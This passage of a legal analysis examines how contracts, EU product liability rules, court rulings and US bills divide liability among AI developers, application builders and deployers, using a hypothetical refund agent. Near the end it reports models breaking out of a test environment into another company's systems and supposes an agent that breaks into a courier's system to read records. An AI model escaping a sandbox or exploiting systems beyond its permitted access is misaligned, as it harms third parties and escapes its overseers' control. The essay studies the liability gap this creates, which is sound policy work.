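| Limit on the provider's liability | Fees from the previous 12 months | Payments from the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No liability for the agent's actions, except for losses that gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly causes |
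| Outsiders' claims that the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None in these additional terms |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Claims related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its applications, its content or its breaches of the agreement | Claims arising from the agent's phone calls |
| Human review | The customer decides where it is appropriate | Users of agents must provide oversight that suits the task | The customer must use appropriate review before payments, deletions and other listed actions |

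"As is" means the customer takes the service with any faults it has. Gross negligence is extreme carelessness. The 12-month caps also protect customers, because they limit what either company can owe the other.

Indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses, fall outside both caps, and developers and customers promise different things. Anthropic and OpenAI will defend a customer against a claim that it infringed someone's copyright, but not against a shopper's claim over a double charge. OpenAI's customer has to cover any outsider's claim related to the application it built. The developer's indemnity may cover the main risk for a company that publishes text from a model, but it does not cover the wrong payments that a company whose agent charges cards has more reason to fear.

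Even the protection against copyright claims has gaps that matter for agents. Both developers exclude claims that arise from combining their models' output with other companies' technology, which is most of what an application builder does. OpenAI also withdraws its indemnity for output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, which gives the customer a reason to leave them on.

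There is weak evidence that such terms are common. State of AI, an anonymous reference site, gives figures from March 2025 that it attributes to TermScout, a contract-analysis company, and Stanford's CodeX centre. In these figures, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, 33% offer an indemnity for intellectual property, and 17% of contracts promise that the product will match its documentation. The site doesn't state the sample size or who paid for the survey, so the percentages may describe a small or unusual group of contracts. It also lists Anthropic's cap as the greater of six months' fees or $100, which differs from Anthropic's current terms.

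### An agent that makes phone calls

In late October 2026, SpaceXSI announced that Grok Bot could make phone calls. The agent works through phone menus, waits on hold and negotiates bills (PYMNTS, *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*, 2026). In a demonstration by Peter Yang, who makes technology videos, it spent about 25 minutes on the phone with the internet company Comcast, turned down three offers of extra services and asked for Yang's approval before accepting a lower price (Hembree, *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*, 2026). Yang reported saving nearly $500 a year.

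The Grok Bot Terms make the customer the "caller of record" and "solely responsible" for the agent's calls. The customer must comply with US law on automated calls, obtain consent from the people the agent calls, and indemnify the provider against claims arising from the calls. The customer is also responsible for actions it did not intend or authorise.

The provider keeps much of the control. It owns the temporary phone numbers and can end any call or suspend all calling. The customer cannot turn off the announcement that a virtual assistant is calling.

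This division is hard to defend when the provider's own software fails. A user might set the agent to ask before accepting any offer, but an ordinary bug could skip that step and commit the user to a two-year contract. Cursor describes approval controls as aids and accepts no liability when they fail to prevent an action. Unless the bug resulted from gross negligence, the user would bear the cost despite having used the control as intended. Only the provider could have found the bug, so the provider should pay under each of the principles of capacity, knowledge joined with control, and the cheapest cost avoider.

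Some controls help users supervise an agent. EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* describes a calling feature in Grok, SpaceXSI's assistant, that requires approval before every call. Users can follow a live transcript, join the conversation or hang up. But a user who reads the transcript throughout a 25-minute call saves little time by using an agent.

RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026) reports that in mid-October Musk said the company would pay if its agent made a mistaken purchase, but gave no details. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, still make the user responsible for the agent's actions and any resulting costs. So do the Grok Bot Terms, which Hembree dates to 31 October. A court might give a public promise some weight, but a customer would be much safer with the same promise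 in the contract.

### Moving a cost between firms

Suppose the refund agent charges 2,000 customers twice. The retailer returns the extra payments and spends another $90,000 on staff time, card fees and compensation for customers who went overdrawn. The retailer pays the software firm $30,000 a year, and the firm pays the developer $50,000 a year for all its clients. Both contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees, so the retailer can recover at most $30,000 from the firm, and the firm at most $50,000 from the developer.

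If the firm broke its contract by leaving out the reference numbers, the retailer can recover at most $30,000 and bears the other $60,000 itself. It may recover less, because some of its costs may count as indirect losses, which these contracts usually exclude.

The firm could try to recover its $30,000 from the developer. That is below the developer's cap, but the firm would first have to show that the developer broke a promise. If the developer supplied the model "as is", a tendency to repeat requests may not break any promise, in which case the developer would pay nothing.

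The retailer could instead pay the software firm a higher fee for an indemnity that covers all $90,000. Customers get their money back under either contract, so the companies can reasonably choose between them. Even with the cap, the firm can still have a financial reason to be careful. If adding reference numbers costs $1,000, the firm saves money by adding them whenever the chance of a $30,000 payout is above about 3%.

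An indemnity can also move costs towards the smaller company. If customers sued the developer directly and won $20,000, and the developer spent $60,000 on lawyers, the software firm could owe the full $80,000 under a clause like OpenAI's, because the claim relates to the firm's application and no cap applies. The developer's liability to the firm, however, would be capped at $50,000. If the firm went bankrupt, its indemnity would be worth little and the developer would have to bear the cost itself.

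### Giving another firm a task

Contracts work well for assigning tasks because companies can make them more specific than a statute. The retailer could require the software firm to send a reference number with every payment and to test each new model on 200 past returns. The firm could ask the developer for 14 days' notice of updates and three months' access to the old model. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires written agreements for high-risk systems, but suppliers of other systems, such as a shoe shop's, can make them voluntarily.

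Standard terms give most supervision and correction tasks to the customer. OpenAI promises to notify customers of an update only if the update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to give 30 days' notice that it is leaving, but leaving would not bring the old model back. An update that makes a model repeat requests when a tool is slow arguably removes no function, so OpenAI might not have to give notice of it.

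A duty of human review can require a lot of work. Under terms like Cursor's, the retailer would have to use appropriate review before its agent handled money. If the agent dealt with 300 refunds and exchanges a day and each took a person two minutes to check, the checks would take ten hours a day, more than one full-time job. Checking only the 30 exchanges that charge a customer's card would take an hour. The retailer could choose the shorter check as "appropriate", but after a failure the provider could argue that the retailer should have checked more.

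SpaceXSI (2026) describes how it supervised Grok Bot in its own customer support. At first, the agent could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change it made in the company's systems. The team later recorded and evaluated every run. SpaceXSI estimates that it might otherwise have hired 200 more people, so the supervision evidently did not cancel out the savings. A contract can require a shop with two employees to review its agent's work, but the shop would still have nobody to build such a system or do the reviews.

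Providers' terms also tend to allow them to stop an agent without requiring them to do so. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is using its service unlawfully, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. A developer therefore has one less reason to hesitate when an agent is charging people twice, since the customer would have little prospect of suing over the interruption. But Anthropic does not promise to act, so a retailer that wants someone available to stop its agent at weekends has to arrange that separately.

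### People who never signed

The developer's contract with the software firm might say that the developer is not responsible for anything the agent does. A customer who has paid twice did not agree to that contract, so the clause does not remove any claim the law gives her against the developer. At most, the developer can pay her and then recover the money from the firm.

The retailer's contract may make the software firm "solely responsible" for payments, but the retailer still owes the customer her money, as with a non-delegable duty. If the software firm cannot reimburse the retailer, the retailer bears the loss. The clause would not satisfy the UK's Competition and Markets Authority either.

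Naming the user as "caller of record" has the same limit. An employee who answers a call from Grok Bot has not accepted its terms, and neither has a regulator such as the US Federal Communications Commission. A court or regulator would decide for itself who was responsible for an unlawful call. Hembree also notes that a company's terms do not settle every question of liability.

The indemnity may not protect SpaceXSI much in practice. If the agent threatened an employee who then won $50,000 from SpaceXSI, the company could demand that sum from the user. But Grok Bot comes with subscriptions that start at $30 a month, and many subscribers could not pay that much in damages.

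xAI's terms can support a claim against a user who accepted them, but they cannot block a claim by a victim who did not. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material while the company was facing lawsuits that argued it was responsible.

A provider can extend its terms to more people by requiring its customers to pass them on. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses require customers to bind their own users to terms that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as its own do. The shoe shop could do something similar by making shoppers click "I agree" before they chat with the refund agent. Shoppers would then have agreed to the terms, but the law might not allow those terms.

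### Legal limits on disclaimers

Many disclaimers apply only "to the fullest extent permitted by law". This wording helps the rest of a clause remain enforceable if part of it is unlawful, but it also makes the clause's scope depend on the applicable law, so a reader cannot tell from the clause alone how much protection the company has.

No contract can exclude or limit a company's liability to an injured person under the revised EU Product Liability Directive. The Directive covers software and will apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The ban would protect people if an agent's fault injured them or destroyed their private files. It would not help the shoe shop's customers, because the Directive does not cover purely financial losses.

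Rules on unfair terms are more useful to consumers. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. A term that let the retailer keep a second payment for the same exchange would almost certainly not bind the shopper, even if they had clicked "I agree".

Businesses get less protection from each other. In the UK, a company that uses its standard terms can generally limit its liability to another business only as far as is reasonable. But under Anthropic's terms, Irish law governs contracts with UK customers, so a British software firm may be unable to rely on that rule. California law governs contracts with customers outside Europe, and it does not let a company contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. Anthropic's liability cap has no stated exception for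 wilful misconduct, but a California court would probably apply one.

Disclaimers also have a limited effect on a firm's duties to regulators. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk under the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the provider's intended use for the system decides its classification. A bare disclaimer therefore does not keep a system out of the high-risk class. If the software firm designs and advertises its agent for ranking job applicants, a "not for hiring" clause in its terms does not change the agent's purpose.

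Adding a human reviewer would not exempt the firm either, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. Dividing the work among several linked agents would also fail, since the draft guidelines treat the combination as a single system when its joint purpose is high-risk.

But if the firm really does build and sell its agent only for shoe returns, a restriction that rules out hiring describes the product accurately. Under the exemption in Article 25, the restriction can also free the firm from having to help a shop that uses the agent for hiring anyway. That effect comes from the Act, and a contract alone could not produce it.

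The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced that September, would go further. Section 201 would forbid a developer to use a contract with a deployer to waive any right, rule out any court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability for harm that its product causes. A similar ban would apply to the terms and conditions that developers and deployers attach to AI products. Clauses that broke these rules would be unenforceable. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

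The bill counts financial injury as harm, so section 201 could affect the refund agent's contracts. A clause that sent disputes over such injury to private arbitration, as Anthropic's terms do, would probably fail. The effect on liability caps is less certain. A cap of $50,000 may be reasonable when the likely loss is $30,000, but not when the agent could wipe $1,000,000 worth of records, and courts would have to decide which caps are reasonable.

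Section 201 does not mention indemnities, and its wording supports either allowing or barring them. A developer could argue that an indemnity from the software firm waives nobody's rights, because the victim can still sue the developer and the firm only reimburses it. The firm could reply that a developer that never bears the final cost has limited its liability unreasonably.

### Should firms be free to place the risk?

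The main argument for leaving this division to contracts is that companies that understand a risk can often allocate it better than a statute can. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss, and the software firm can reduce that chance to 0.1% with a spending limit that costs it almost nothing. If the firm carries the risk, it has a strong reason to set the limit, because doing so cuts its expected loss from $10,000 to $1,000 a year.

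If a statute put the risk on the developer, the developer might be unable to tell whether the firm had set the limit. It would then have to charge for an expected loss of up to $10,000, which could nearly double the price for a firm that pays $12,000 a year for the model. A statute could try to allow for such differences, but the legislature would know much less about them than the two companies do. Tsoy's model of bargaining gives some support to this view, because in it, moving liability between the companies changes only the fee.

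This argument assumes that both companies understand the risk and can bargain over it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller providers and startups that can barely test or fix the underlying model. The institute does not say how many such contracts exist, but the standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI largely fit the description. A small software firm typically accepts them with a click, and Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. If agents widen the gaps in knowledge between companies, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue, the objection becomes stronger, because a firm cannot sensibly price a risk it does not understand.

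The institute's model law would void any contract that forced another company to indemnify the developer of a frontier model (one of the most powerful general-purpose models). It would also bar forced arbitration and liability waivers. But the law would apply only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so it would not protect a firm that had to indemnify a developer over double charges.

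Both sides are right about different risks. The software firm knows its payment code best, so it can fairly bear the cost of a missing reference number. It cannot inspect the model, so it makes much less sense for the firm to give an uncapped indemnity for the effects of an unannounced update. The two companies could agree that the developer pays for losses traceable to a change it did not announce and the firm pays for losses traceable to its own code.

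A large customer might be able to negotiate such a clause. A small firm probably could not on its own, but it might get one if many customers were required to demand the same terms, as financial firms were under the UK regulator's outsourcing rules.

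## Who must pay when a duty has been neglected and someone is harmed?

A customer who has paid twice can reclaim the money from the retailer under the contract of sale. Other people harmed by an agent may have no contract with any of the companies. If the harm is worse than a lost payment, or the retailer cannot pay, the victim has to rely on liability law.

Under a fault-based rule such as negligence, a victim must show that a company took less than reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. Product liability is often strict, but the victim must still show that the product was defective.

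### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. An agent is therefore a product. The application builder is normally its manufacturer, and the model is a component.

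A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by its defective product, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective, unless the cause was the product's design or the instructions the product's manufacturer gave to the component maker.

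A retailer can become an agent's manufacturer, though not merely by using it. The definition quoted by DataGuidance, a legal reference service, includes a company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on a product. A shop that gives the agent its own brand might qualify. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service would also qualify. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

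The rules on updates matter most for agents. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Another company's update counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. A software firm that lets a developer replace the model in the firm's agent may therefore be liable for the new model's defects. The rule on missing updates also gives firms a financial reason to correct known dangers, even in agents that the AI Act does not class as high-risk.

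Victims get help proving their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. It can also defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

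The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. If the software firm builds a paid agent on such a model, the firm is liable for the model's defects and the volunteers who made it are not.

### What the refund agent's victims could claim

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. Victims can also recover financial losses that result from the covered harms, such as lost wages.

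| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Another possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| A customer pays twice for one exchange | No, the loss is purely financial | Against the retailer, under the contract of sale |
| The agent deletes a customer's private photos | Yes | For negligence |
| The agent wipes the retailer's order records | No, the victim is a company | Against the software firm, under their contract |
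| A hiring agent rejects an applicant because of her sex | Not by itself | Under discrimination law |
| The agent's error injures a customer | Yes | For negligence |

Suppose a warehouse worker asks to exchange a pair of steel-toed boots for a larger size. The retailer has none left, so the agent sends a pair that looks the same but has no steel in the toes. A crate falls on her foot and breaks three toes. Her treatment and lost wages come to €40,000. The updated model had treated the two pairs as equivalent, the software firm had told the agent to offer the nearest match, and the retailer's catalogue did not clearly mark which boots were protective.

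She could claim the whole €40,000 from the software firm if a court found the agent defective. The retailer's poor catalogue would not reduce what the firm owed her. If the model itself was a defective component, she could claim the whole sum from the developer instead, because the two companies would be jointly and severally liable. The developer would argue that its model was sound and that the firm's "nearest match" instruction caused the error. The retailer is probably not a manufacturer, but it may owe her damages for negligence or for sending the wrong boots.

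The company that pays can seek a share from the others under national law. If a court held the developer 60% responsible and the software firm 40%, a firm that had paid the worker the full €40,000 could recover €24,000 from the developer. If the firm went bankrupt before paying, the worker could still collect the full sum from the developer, which would probably never recover the firm's €16,000 share.

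The Directive makes an exception for small software companies. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product cannot seek a share of the compensation from that company if the manufacturer has agreed to waive this right. The injured person can still sue the small company directly.

The firms might object that the agent supplied only information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the European Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The refund agent did more than give advice by choosing the boots and having them sent. The objection would be stronger if the agent had only told the worker that a pair she already owned was safe.

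The agent's release date also matters, because products released by 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules. If the software firm released its agent in 2025, the worker's claim could therefore depend on whether the new model counted as a substantial modification, which is also a difficult question under the AI Act.

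### Rulings on a chatbot, a hiring tool and search summaries

Courts have had few chances to divide liability among the companies behind an AI agent. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports few precedents on who must pay for damage an agent causes or how careful a company must be. The closest rulings concern simpler AI systems.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website stating that Air Canada did not reduce fares after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused.

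A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply. The decision does not bind other courts, and it leaves open whether the airline could recover the money from a company that had built the chatbot, since no such company was a party.

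*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a victim can sue the supplier instead of the deployer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, claiming that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

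In July 2024, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the main claims proceed. US discrimination law covers an employer's "agent", in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Lin held that Workday could be one if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. She distinguished this from supplying a tool such as a spreadsheet, which only applies the employer's own criteria. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either order whether the software discriminated.

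If the theory succeeds, an application builder could be liable alongside its customers. An applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring version of the refund agent could then sue the builder even if the shop had no money. But the theory depends on what the employer delegated, so it would be harder to apply to a model developer that had never agreed to screen anyone.

The third ruling came from a German court in June 2026. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities." German courts are generally free to depart from one another's rulings, so another court could decide differently.

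Google built the model, the search product and the service, so the court did not have to divide liability between companies. Like the Canadian tribunal, it refused to shift the duty to check onto users, so neither company could escape liability by arguing that a more careful reader would have avoided the loss.

### The excuse that California forbids

Air Canada's apparent defence would also fail in California. AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

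California's AB 316 does not determine who must pay. If the warehouse worker sued there, the developer, the software firm and the retailer could not argue in their defense that the agent caused the harm autonomously. They could still blame one another, because the law expressly allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law also creates no new duty, so a company that had taken reasonable care could still win a negligence case.

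Other California law partly fills the gap. Suppose a jury in a negligence case awarded the worker $40,000 for treatment and lost wages and $60,000 for pain, and found the retailer 20% at fault. She could generally collect the full $40,000 from the retailer but only $12,000 of the $60,000, because the state limits each defendant's liability for pain to its share of the fault.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would bar the same excuse and treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, with each company's share reflecting its contribution to the harm.

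### Whom the American bills put first

Congress has not settled the question, and the main proposals answer it differently.

| Proposal | Whom it puts first | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer | Reasonable care, plus strict liability for defective products | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Neither, since each has its own duty | Reasonable safeguards for developers, knowing recklessness for operators | Announced in October 2026 |
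| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | The developer | Strict liability | Discussion draft, released in October 2026 |

Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, a developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. That probably includes the software firm as well as the company that trained the model. A victim can win by proving careless design, a careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect is strict, meaning the developer pays even if it took "all possible care".

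The bill is less strict than this suggests. A victim who alleges careless design must usually prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. In the boots example, she might have to show that the developer could have designed the model to ask before treating two pairs as equivalent. Bexis (2025), on a blog about drug and device law, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which are departures from the intended design.

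A deployer is normally liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. If a victim sues both the developer and the deployer, and the deployer has done neither, the court must dismiss the deployer on request, provided that the developer is in the case and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place and then try to recover the money, so that the victim does not bear the loss.

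The rule does not cover neglected supervision. If the retailer used the agent as intended but ignored complaints for a month, it would have neither modified nor misused the agent, so the AI LEAD Act would give a customer no claim based on that neglect. State law might, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. Unlike the EU Directive, the bill counts financial injury as harm, which would include the double charges themselves.

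The AI Agent Accountability Act would cover only hacking. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the bill on 1 October 2026, and Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and create civil and criminal liability. According to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

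These duties follow what each company can do, because the developer can limit a model's abilities and the operator can choose where to use it. But they are unequal, since a developer could be liable for a danger it should have noticed, while an operator that never asked what its agent could do might not be. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that when Hawley first described the plan, he spoke of "reckless" design and "reckless" deployment. That wording would have made the two duties more equal.

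Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released her draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft goes further than the other two proposals but is the furthest from becoming law. Both newer proposals face the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

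### Should developers pay regardless of fault?

One argument for strict liability, made by the Future of Life Institute, is that proving negligence is an impossible burden for victims when only a few laboratories know how decisions about design, training and safety were made. Even when the evidence exists, proving negligence can cost too much. If experts would charge €100,000 to examine the model, the worker with the €40,000 injury has no reason to sue, however careless the developer was. The institute wants strict liability only for catastrophes, but the cost of proof deters small claims most.

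Strict liability can also spread a rare loss across everyone who uses the product, rather than leaving an uncompensated victim to bear it alone. If one exchange in a million leads to a €40,000 injury, the developer could cover the cost by adding four cents to the price of each exchange.

Another argument relies on an old rule about dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held that someone who keeps a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage if it does escape. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) that a lawyer could use this rule against a company whose AI escapes from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. US courts do not apply the rule to common activities,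 but Desai thinks it could cover experimental systems that most people cannot obtain. The rule is a poor fit for a shoe shop's customer-service agent, because such agents are common and few of them threaten anyone's safety.

The main objection to strict liability for developers is that they do not control how others use their models. A general-purpose model may contribute to every error of every agent built on it. If contributing were enough for liability, the developer would have to pay when a shop gave its agent the wrong price list. A rule therefore needs a further test, such as whether the model was defective, and the parties then again argue about what the developer should have done. The AI LEAD Act's test of a reasonable alternative design is very close to a test of whether the developer was careless.

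Fault-based rules can also hold liable every company that neglected a duty, including the retailer that ignored complaints. Strict liability for developers alone would give deployers less reason to monitor their agents. Negligence rulings can also guide other firms. If a court rules that a builder should have sent reference numbers with its payment requests, other builders learn that they should send them too, whereas strict liability only requires the developer to pay.

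Fault may be hard to judge fairly when nobody can predict what a model will do. Pearson (2026) concludes that the law should shield end users from negligence claims because AI models are so complex, unpredictable and quick to change. This argument is persuasive for consumers, but much less so for a retailer, which can limit its agent's spending without understanding the model.

Strict and fault-based liability can operate together. The EU Directive leaves ordinary negligence claims in place, so the injured worker could sue the software firm over a defect and the retailer over its catalogue. The argument for strict liability is strongest for physical injury, where the loss can ruin the victim and the companies hold the evidence. It is weaker for an extra charge of €80, which the retailer already has to repay.

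### Harm for which no one is liable

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable for such an intrusion under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A person who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that the question is more complex when an agent does it. The statute requires intent, and the company may not have intended the intrusion.

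Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Suppose the refund agent needs to know whether a courier has collected a pair of shoes. The courier's system does not respond, so the agent exploits a weakness in it and reads the records. The courier then spends $50,000 finding and closing the breach. The developer had tested the model for this behaviour, the software firm had restricted the agent's tools, and the retailer had been monitoring the agent.

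The hacking law may not apply, because nobody intended the intrusion. A negligence claim fails if all three companies took reasonable care, and US courts often reject such claims for purely financial losses. The EU Directive would not help the courier, because it is a company. AB 316 would stop the three companies from blaming the agent, but they would not need that defense to avoid liability.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more confident in existing civil law. At the Senate hearing covered by Roll Call, he said that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations, and that consumer protection law could also be used. A court might decide, for instance, that giving an agent the ability to break into computers was careless in itself. Like Weil, however, Ohm accepts that the need to prove intent could limit the hacking laws. He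 also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

The law can reasonably leave some losses with the people who suffer them. If a careful driver skids on unexpected ice and hits a fence, the fence's owner may have to pay for the repair. The courier's position is worse because it would have had a claim if a person had done the same thing. If a clerk at the shop had broken into the system to trace the parcel, the clerk would have been liable. The retailer might also have been liable, since employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. An agent cannot commit a legal wrong, so the retailer cannot be liable for one in the same way.

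The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress close this gap by ensuring the law assigns liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight. It also recommends joint and several liability. Congress would still have to decide which company to hold liable. Comparing the agent to an employee supports choosing the retailer, which put the agent to work, while comparing it to a product supports choosing the developer, which could limit the model's hacking ability for every customer at once.

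The AI LEAD Act might not help the courier even if the model were defective. It counts companies among possible claimants, but lets only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue. Hawley and Murphy's bill would not help either if the developer's safeguards were reasonable and the retailer knew of no danger. Trahan's draft might help the courier, because reasonable care would not be a defense for the developer.
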